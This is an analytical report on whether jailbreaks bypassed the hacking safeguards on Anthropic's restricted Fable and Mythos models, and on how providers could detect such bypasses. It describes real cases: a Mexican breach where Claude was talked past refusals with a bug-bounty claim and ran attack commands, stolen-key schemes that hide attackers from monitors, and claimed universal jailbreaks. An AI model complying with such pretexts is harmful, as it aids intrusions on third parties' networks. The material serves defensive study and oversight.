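Working closely with the government, Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Poireault (2026) repeats the figure in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* and attributes it to Anthropic.

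A 99% block rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that has blocked a request once will probably block a close copy of it. A run of 69 similar blocks would also be easy to notice for anyone monitoring the account. The figure is best read as showing that Anthropic closed this particular gap well enough to make it unattractive to attackers.

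The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how much more often, but even a small increase would affect many people. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million coding requests use the Amazon technique and that the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the rest. It would stop 99 of the 100 attacks and interrupt about 5,000 ordinary requests, or roughly 50 for every attack stopped. Since the technique seems to have given attackers nothing new, blocking it added very little security directly, though it may have persuaded the government to let the model return.

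In June, Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence. Anthropic did block it, so the first part of her prediction was too strong, but the second part held up well. Within two months, Anthropic was moving in the direction she had wanted.

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, lets any user search source code for flaws. That seems to include what Fable 5 had refused to do for Amazon's researchers. Anthropic reports that the new safeguards also raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Fable 5's safeguards were looser at launch than after the Amazon fix, so Fable 5.1 appears to have more than reversed the increase in false alarms from that fix. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer cyber interruptions per session for some users. It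 also quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users had been looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

Customers' complaints may therefore have influenced the loosening as much as any new view of the risk did. Anthropic still blocks exploit development for general users, which includes the output in the Amazon report that most resembled an attack.

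### Pliny's universal technique

Pliny's statement of 24 July is the broadest of the three claims and has the least evidence. He doesn't appear to have disclosed the technique since, and no developer or independent tester appears to have confirmed or refuted his claim.

The claim is also vague, because "universal" can mean that a technique works on many models or that it unblocks a wide range of dangerous tasks on one model. Pliny's wording clearly covers the first sense. A method that gets every major model to stop refusing would justify the statement, but it could still leave Fable 5's classifiers running, as Anthropic says his June method did.

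Such a technique is plausible. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, and the UK AI Security Institute had needed only hours to build a jailbreak for single hacking questions. But FAR.AI's search in July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a technique that worked on both would have succeeded against the two models FAR.AI found hardest to break. That search left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, though, and Pliny could have been using one.

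ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that Anthropic said in September it had found no critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. This doesn't rule out Pliny's claim, because a secret technique could be powerful and still fall short of critical on Anthropic's severity scale.

Pliny usually publishes, so the silence about this claimed universal jailbreak is unusual. It doesn't indicate whether the jailbreak is real, because Pliny could be withholding it, which would be responsible, or could have nothing to show.

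Pliny's secrecy may not have kept the technique from the companies, though. Fable 5 runs only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so if he tried the technique on Fable 5, his prompts passed through Anthropic's systems. Under the 30-day retention rule, Anthropic probably kept a copy of them for a while, whether or not anyone there recognised what they were. Developers of other hosted models he tried it on would also have had his prompts for as long as they keep users' requests.

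Pliny could prove the claim without publishing the prompts. An independent tester could watch him run the technique on hacking tasks he hadn't seen before, and publish only the results. He could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompts, a short code that would later prove he had them on a given date, although it wouldn't show that they worked. He could also report the technique privately to Anthropic through its HackerOne programme. Without any of this, there is no basis for saying that a safeguard failed or that anyone obtained restricted capability.

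### Claims since September

The testing of Fable 5.1 was more careful than the testing behind either of Pliny's claims. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence added the model to an automated red-team study that had covered Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in June. The expanded version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), uses the same number of harmful requests but counts an attack as successful only if four of five judge models agree that it worked, up from two of three. All the models resisted most of the attacks. The requests span ten categories of harm, so a successful attack shows that a safeguard failed, but not necessarily one against hacking. The judges assess text and don't run exploits, so the study doesn't show what the models can do once bypassed.

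Trajectory Labs' sessions with Fable 5.1 remain the most informative hacking case, but nobody has published a run of the weaker model without Fable's help. Fable 5.2, released in November, doesn't appear to have drawn a documented claim of this kind.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Fable 5.1 sucht Lücken, Astra wird eingehegt*, points out that on the day Anthropic opened up flaw-finding in Fable 5.1, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its highest level of cyber risk and narrowed access to it. OpenAI's own tests remain the best evidence of how well the GPT-6 models resist jailbreaks. OpenAI counts the prompts that Astra failed to refuse as safeguard failures, but the results don't show how good Astra's answers were or whether a classifier would have caught them.

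On 5 December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article from a Greek technology site, described the newest complaint, a security researcher's dispute with Anthropic. In July, the researcher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had described seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market flotation, the researcher tried one of the two again and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic didn't answer the reports.

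The article doesn't identify the Claude model, so the claim may have nothing to do with Fable. In its examples, the seven methods got various models to give instructions for making petrol bombs and methamphetamine and advice on enriching uranium. None of these involves hacking, and the article doesn't say which of them Claude produced. If the researcher is right, a safeguard failed twice in the same way, but there is no evidence that anyone obtained the capability reserved for Mythos. The handling of the report is more worrying than the answers, because Anthropic's plan for Fable depends on finding jailbreaks early and closing them quickly. That works only if someone tries the prompts again before a report is marked "resolved".

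## Signs of a bypass in real use, and what their absence shows

Pliny and Amazon's researchers told others what they had done, but an attacker who had recovered Fable 5's hacking ability would probably keep quiet. Detecting a bypass in real use therefore depends on the traces it leaves. The table lists six kinds of trace, from weakest to strongest.

| Trace | Innocent explanation | What would rule it out |
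|---|---|---|
| A forum advert for a jailbreak | The seller is lying, or is selling another model | Trying the product on new tasks while the provider confirms which model answers |
| Blocked requests followed by a success | An honest user reworded a harmless request, or the provider loosened a classifier | Reading the answer, and checking which model wrote it and what the rules allowed that day |
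| Linked accounts repeating one pattern | Strangers share a reseller or a public tool | One account resuming a task where a banned one stopped |
| Provider logs of a completed harmful task | The user had permission, or the model wrongly reported success | Asking the target's owner whether anyone authorised the attack and whether it worked |
| Files from an attacker's server | Someone forged or mislabelled them, or several models shared the work | Matching the files to the provider's logs |
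| A real attack tied to one model | The attack happened, but the link to the model is a guess | The model's name or access keys inside the malware, or matching logs |

The ranking depends on how much of an attack each trace covers. An advert is only a claim, and traffic patterns show only that somebody kept trying. Logs show what the model wrote, and an attacker's files or victims can show whether it worked. Two matching traces, such as a transcript on an attacker's server and the provider's own log, are stronger evidence than any single trace. Even then, someone would have to test whether a freely available model could have given the same help before calling the incident a bypass.

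### Suspicious patterns in the traffic

The forum posts about Fable 5 from launch week belong in the first row because nobody has reported testing what they offered. Only the provider can see the next two kinds of trace.

A jailbreak can appear in the logs as a blocked request followed by a successful one. The same sequence appears when a programmer makes a harmless request that falls within the safety margin, is blocked, and rewords it. If, for illustration, one in 10,000 such sequences came from an attacker, a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would have about a 90% chance of seeing no attackers.

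The user's actions after the success are more informative. Claims Journal (2026) reports research by Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, on break-ins at Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025. Claude first warned the attacker about signs of bad intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. A programmer who finally gets an answer presumably goes back to programming, while thousands of commands on somebody else's network are much harder to explain innocently.

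Linked accounts can also mislead investigators into treating several companies as one actor. According to Anthropic, some of the fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used to copy Claude carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too, because one proxy service can supply several companies.

Attackers also share software. Several operations in Anthropic's September report ran on public frameworks such as PentAGI, which automate an attack from the first scan to the theft of data. Markovic reports that on 13 November the FBI warned about another such tool, ARTEX, which attackers had been using since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others. Two groups that download the same tool may send a model nearly identical instructions without knowing of each other.

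Work that continues from one account to another is better evidence of a single attacker. The espionage group in Changsha saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each session could continue from the last. If a new account starts with the same private target list as one the provider banned the day before, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### What a provider's logs can confirm

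Logs of a completed harmful task are the first trace that could show someone used a restricted capability. But the user may have had permission for the task, or may only claim to have had it, as the Mexican attacker did by telling Claude the work was for a bug bounty. The provider can find out by asking the target's owner, although that means telling a company it may have been hacked.

The task may also have failed. Google's analysts say defenders now face a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't". If an attacker asks only for code and runs it elsewhere, the provider sees the code but not whether it worked.

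In most of the operations described in Anthropic's September report, AI systems directed the attack or carried out parts of it. The logs of such an operation can include the target system's replies, so investigators can often see whether a command worked. These logs are therefore better evidence than logs of someone asking a chatbot for advice.

An exploit in Fable's logs is also more suspicious than one in Mythos 5's, because that model's approved users write exploits as part of their jobs. Someone using a stolen Mythos login to write exploits could look like an approved user doing normal work.

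### Files that attackers leave exposed

Gambit found the Mexican case without access to Anthropic's logs. Its researchers were looking for traces of hackers' activity online and came across publicly available material that included long conversations with Claude. They concluded that the attacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

Anthropic then investigated and banned the accounts. Its representative confirmed that the attacker had kept probing Claude until a jailbreak worked, and said that Claude had still refused some demands afterwards. This is close to the strongest public evidence one can expect of a jailbreak in a real attack, because the attacker's own records and Anthropic's account agree that the jailbreak worked.

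Other parts of the story are less settled. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied being breached. Gambit published its account on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to want a dramatic case. Gambit says the attacker asked ChatGPT for advice on moving through networks and avoiding detection. OpenAI says its tools refused the attempts it identified. OpenAI's logs could show which requests ChatGPT answered.

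The attack predates Fable 5, so it can't show a bypass of Fable's safeguards, but it does show that outsiders can find a serious case from the attacker's side. Anthropic's reported comments don't make clear whether it had noticed anything before Gambit raised the matter. The break-ins began in December and Gambit published on 25 February. With the same timing on Fable, the 30-day retention period for the early traffic would end before publication, unless Anthropic had already set that traffic aside.

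An attacker's files can also show that they used AI without showing which model did what. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, who broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in January and February 2026. The attacker had left attack plans, victims' details and source code on an open server. Amazon's investigators worked out that the attacker used at least two commercial AI services, but didn't name them.

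Those files are more credible than a boast because they included notes on failures. The attacker wrote that systems were already patched or the necessary connections were closed, and that one victim's main systems were well protected.

The exploit_agent server that Google's analysts found this autumn is harder to interpret because its software was connected to several commercial and local models. A comment in Russian in one configuration file described the AI keys as being for automatic exploitation. Investigators would still need a record of each request to know which model wrote a particular exploit. If the server had held a key for Fable 5, that would have shown only that the attacker could send requests to that model.

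### Google's AI-developed zero-day

A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had, for the first time, found attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan and thinks it may have prevented any use of the exploit.

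Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The script was full of tutorial-style comments, was laid out like a textbook, and included an invented severity score for the flaw. The type of flaw also suggested that a model had helped. The tool's developer had added an exception that contradicted the purpose of the login check. Conventional scanners tend to miss such mistakes because nothing crashes, but the best language models can often infer what the code was meant to do.

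The script's style is better evidence that AI wrote it than that AI found the flaw. A person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the script, and the comments would look much the same. The flaw is an error of logic, which supports Google's wider conclusion, but people find such errors too.

None of this identifies the model. Tutorial-style comments and tidy formatting are common to many models trained on similar code, and several leading models can reason about a developer's intentions. *‘It’s here’* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Google said only that the model was most likely neither Gemini nor Claude Mythos. Google can presumably check its own records for Gemini, but it didn't explain how it reached its view on Mythos, which was then available only to approved organisations and whoever had got in without approval.

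### Why a sophisticated attack doesn't identify the model

An attack that seems too clever for an ordinary model may still have come from one. A skilled attacker can get excellent results from an ordinary model, and supporting software can make up for a lot of the difference between models. Google saw attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude that supplies material from more than 85,000 real software flaws, which helps the model notice errors it might otherwise overlook. Someone who sees only the finished attack can't tell how much came from the person, the add-on or the model.

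The reverse mistake is to infer a skilled team from impressive tools. Amazon's investigators judged the FortiGate attacker's own skill to be low to medium, even though the attacker's programs looked like the work of a well-funded development team. The attacker couldn't fix exploits that failed and usually moved on when a target had decent defences. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports the same trend across criminal and state-backed groups.

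The hacking cases in Anthropic's report are the best evidence against using an attack's sophistication to identify the model behind it. All of them involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. A group whose activity matched public reporting on the Russian spies known as Midnight Blizzard built a system that detected when security software had recognised its malware, then rewrote the malware until it went unnoticed. A lone French-speaking hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs a large share of the world's websites. If attackers can do this with ordinary models, an equally sophisticated attack in the future wouldn't be evidence that someone had bypassed Fable's restrictions.

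Attack statistics have the same weakness. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The increase could be due to a secret bypass of Fable 5, which had returned to the market on 1 July, but it could also be due to better open-weight models, the spread of attack frameworks, or defenders detecting more exploits.

Investigators can sometimes identify the model used in an attack with confidence. PROMPTSPY, an Android malware program, sends a description of the victim's screen to a Google model and follows the instructions it returns. The malware's code names the model as gemini-2.5-flash-lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, so investigators don't have to guess from style. The attackers needed the model to work out where to tap on the phone, not to find unknown flaws.

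This kind of link exists only when the malware contacts the model during the attack. An exploit that someone wrote with Fable last week and runs today needn't contain any reference to Fable, and an attacker can delete comments like those that gave away the May script. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that for every zero-day his team can trace to AI there are "probably many more out there" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His guess is reasonable, but nobody can count the zero-days that leave no trace of AI.

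### What Anthropic reported in September

Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, across seven areas of harm that include hacking, scams, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic says that only one case, which concerned distillation, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. That case is presumably Zhipu's failed attempt. In the hacking section, Anthropic adds that "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos".

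The first statement is about the published cases, which Anthropic says it chose for being notable and new rather than typical. The second seems to cover everything the investigators examined, but it may only repeat the first, since it comes in the middle of a sentence about the case studies. Anthropic could clear this up by saying how much Fable and Mythos traffic it searched and how it searched it.

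The finding is still some evidence. Anthropic can see every request to its models, and its investigators found careful state-backed spies on the weaker ones, so they would probably have noticed a large, clumsy hacking campaign on Fable. Anthropic had also publicly promised to look for one, so missing it would have been very embarrassing.

Fable 5 was available for only about 65 days of a period of up to nine months, though. It was on sale for about three days in June and then from 1 July. Some investigations take longer than 65 days, and one still open in August might not appear in a report published in early September.

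Anthropic was also investigating its own product, which matters even if it was honest, because investigators have to decide which ambiguous cases to pursue and when an answer is harmful enough to count. Nobody outside the company can check those decisions. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the report gives no overall figures on misuse, but that it is more useful than OpenAI's similar reports in one respect, because it gives security teams technical details they can use to look for the same attackers.

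Some of what Anthropic knows comes from outsiders. It found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from an investigative project, and Gambit brought it the Mexican conversations. The Mexican case falls within the report's dates but isn't among its hacking case studies. Anthropic says it selected the cases, so the omission isn't suspicious by itself, but it confirms that the report isn't a complete list.

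Relying on monitors to find a bypass has a more basic problem. A jailbreak that disguises a harmful request well enough to get past the classifiers may also get past Anthropic's later analysis, if both look for similar signs. The monitors could therefore catch a much higher share of ordinary misuse than of misuse by the attackers who matter most here.

Even a perfect search for malicious activity wouldn't find every bypass. The Discord group had access to Mythos Preview but apparently used it only for harmless tasks. Someone who bypassed Fable out of curiosity might likewise do nothing malicious with it.

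An absence of misuse also doesn't show that attackers tried Fable and failed. The spies, criminals and hacktivists in the report were getting what they wanted from Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so they had little reason to spend days on Fable's classifiers and may hardly have tried. Zhipu did try, so its retreat is stronger evidence about the safeguards than the absence of misuse by others.

### How a stolen key hides an attacker

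The French-speaking hacktivist who used stolen API keys for a month had built a tool that searched publicly available software packages for exposed keys and checked which ones worked. The tool also rotated requests among the stolen keys, so that each request went out alongside the real owner's traffic. Using these keys, the hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14.

An attacker with a stolen key can get past most checks on the account, and the real owner's traffic may be heavy and varied enough to hide a few hundred extra requests. If the attacker also has a working jailbreak, the classifiers may not stop those requests either. Anthropic would then have to rely on subtler signs, such as requests from a customer's programs that suddenly involve a political party's website. The real owner might notice an unexpected bill before Anthropic notices any of these signs.

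Anthropic eventually caught the hacktivist, but it doesn't say how or how long the search took. The report includes only people who were caught, so it is unknown how often stolen keys prevent detection altogether.

Attackers can hide behind a victim without stealing an AI key. SecurityBrief describes a case from Google in which an intruder got into a company's cloud account using an access token left exposed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The intruder then switched on AI services in the company's name and asked for more computing power to run them. To the provider, this would look like a company starting to use AI.

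### What finding nothing is worth

The more likely a search was to find a bypass if one existed, the more reassuring it is when it finds none. As an invented example, suppose that before seeing Anthropic's statement, someone thought there was a 30% chance that an attacker had seriously bypassed Fable without anyone noticing. Out of 100 launches like Fable's, about 30 would then have such a bypass.

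If the provider's investigators catch 60% of bypasses, they find 18 of the 30 and miss 12. Assuming no false alarms, they also find nothing in the 70 launches without a bypass. That makes 82 launches with a clean result, and 12 of them, or about 15%, have a hidden bypass. If the investigators catch only 20% of bypasses, they miss 24, so 24 of the 94 launches with a clean result, or about 26%, have a hidden bypass.

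The general formula is

P(bypass | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

where p is the chance of a bypass before the search and d is the share of bypasses that the search would catch.

So the same statement halves the estimate in one case and barely changes it in the other. Finding nothing lowers the chance of a bypass from 30% to below 5% only if the search catches at least about 88% of bypasses. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 10% would end at about 8% if a search that catches one bypass in five found nothing.

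Suppose half of the 30 attackers in the example use their own accounts and the other half use stolen keys. Investigators catch 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, so they miss 6 and 12 attackers respectively. The chance of a hidden bypass after a clean search is then 18 in 88, or about 20%. Two thirds of the remaining bypasses are on stolen keys, so searching ordinary accounts again would be a poor use of the investigators' time.

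A second search helps most if it works differently from the first. Suppose the provider's search catches 20% of bypasses, and outside researchers looking for exposed servers, as Gambit did, independently catch 20% too. If neither finds anything, the estimate falls from 26% to about 22%. Rerunning the provider's monitors on the same logs would presumably miss the same attackers and leave the estimate near 26%.

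The September report gives no figure for d on Fable. Anthropic could estimate it by having testers carry out realistic attacks on the live service, some using borrowed customer keys, without warning the team that watches for misuse. The share of attacks the team caught would be a rough value for d, though probably too high for the most careful attackers, because testers can imitate only the methods they know about. It would still show whether "we found nothing" is closer to the 60% case or the 20% case.

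The calculation applies to what Anthropic said in September about the period to August. For later months, the only evidence is the lack of any announcement, which is weaker because a company might find a bypass and not publish it. If investigators caught 60% of bypasses but the company disclosed only half of those, the public would learn of 30% of all bypasses. The lack of an announcement would then lower the estimate only from 30% to about 23%.

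### What providers have to disclose

Most of the evidence in this area comes from companies that chose to publish it. David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, warned after Anthropic's report that headlines about Claude helping hackers would punish Anthropic for finding them. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he wrote, as Martin reports. A company that investigates less would have less to report and could look safer as a result.

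Public incident databases don't fill the gap. *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, is largely an AI-written summary of Google's announcement. It is useful for finding cases but adds no independent confirmation. Searching such a database for a Fable bypass would mostly show whether a company or newspaper had already reported one.

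State laws require some disclosure, but they are aimed at disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours.

Under the California law, the category closest to a hacking bypass is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. A jailbreak that let someone write a few exploits for unknown flaws would almost certainly not qualify. A theft like the one in Mexico probably would not either, because a person was directing Claude throughout.

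A developer that learns of a genuine bypass of a restricted launch therefore has no duty under SB 53 to report it, unless it leads to harm on that scale. Even when a developer reports an incident, the public may not learn which model was involved. The law exempts the reports from California's public-records rules, and the state's annual summaries, due to begin in 2027, will contain only anonymised, combined information.
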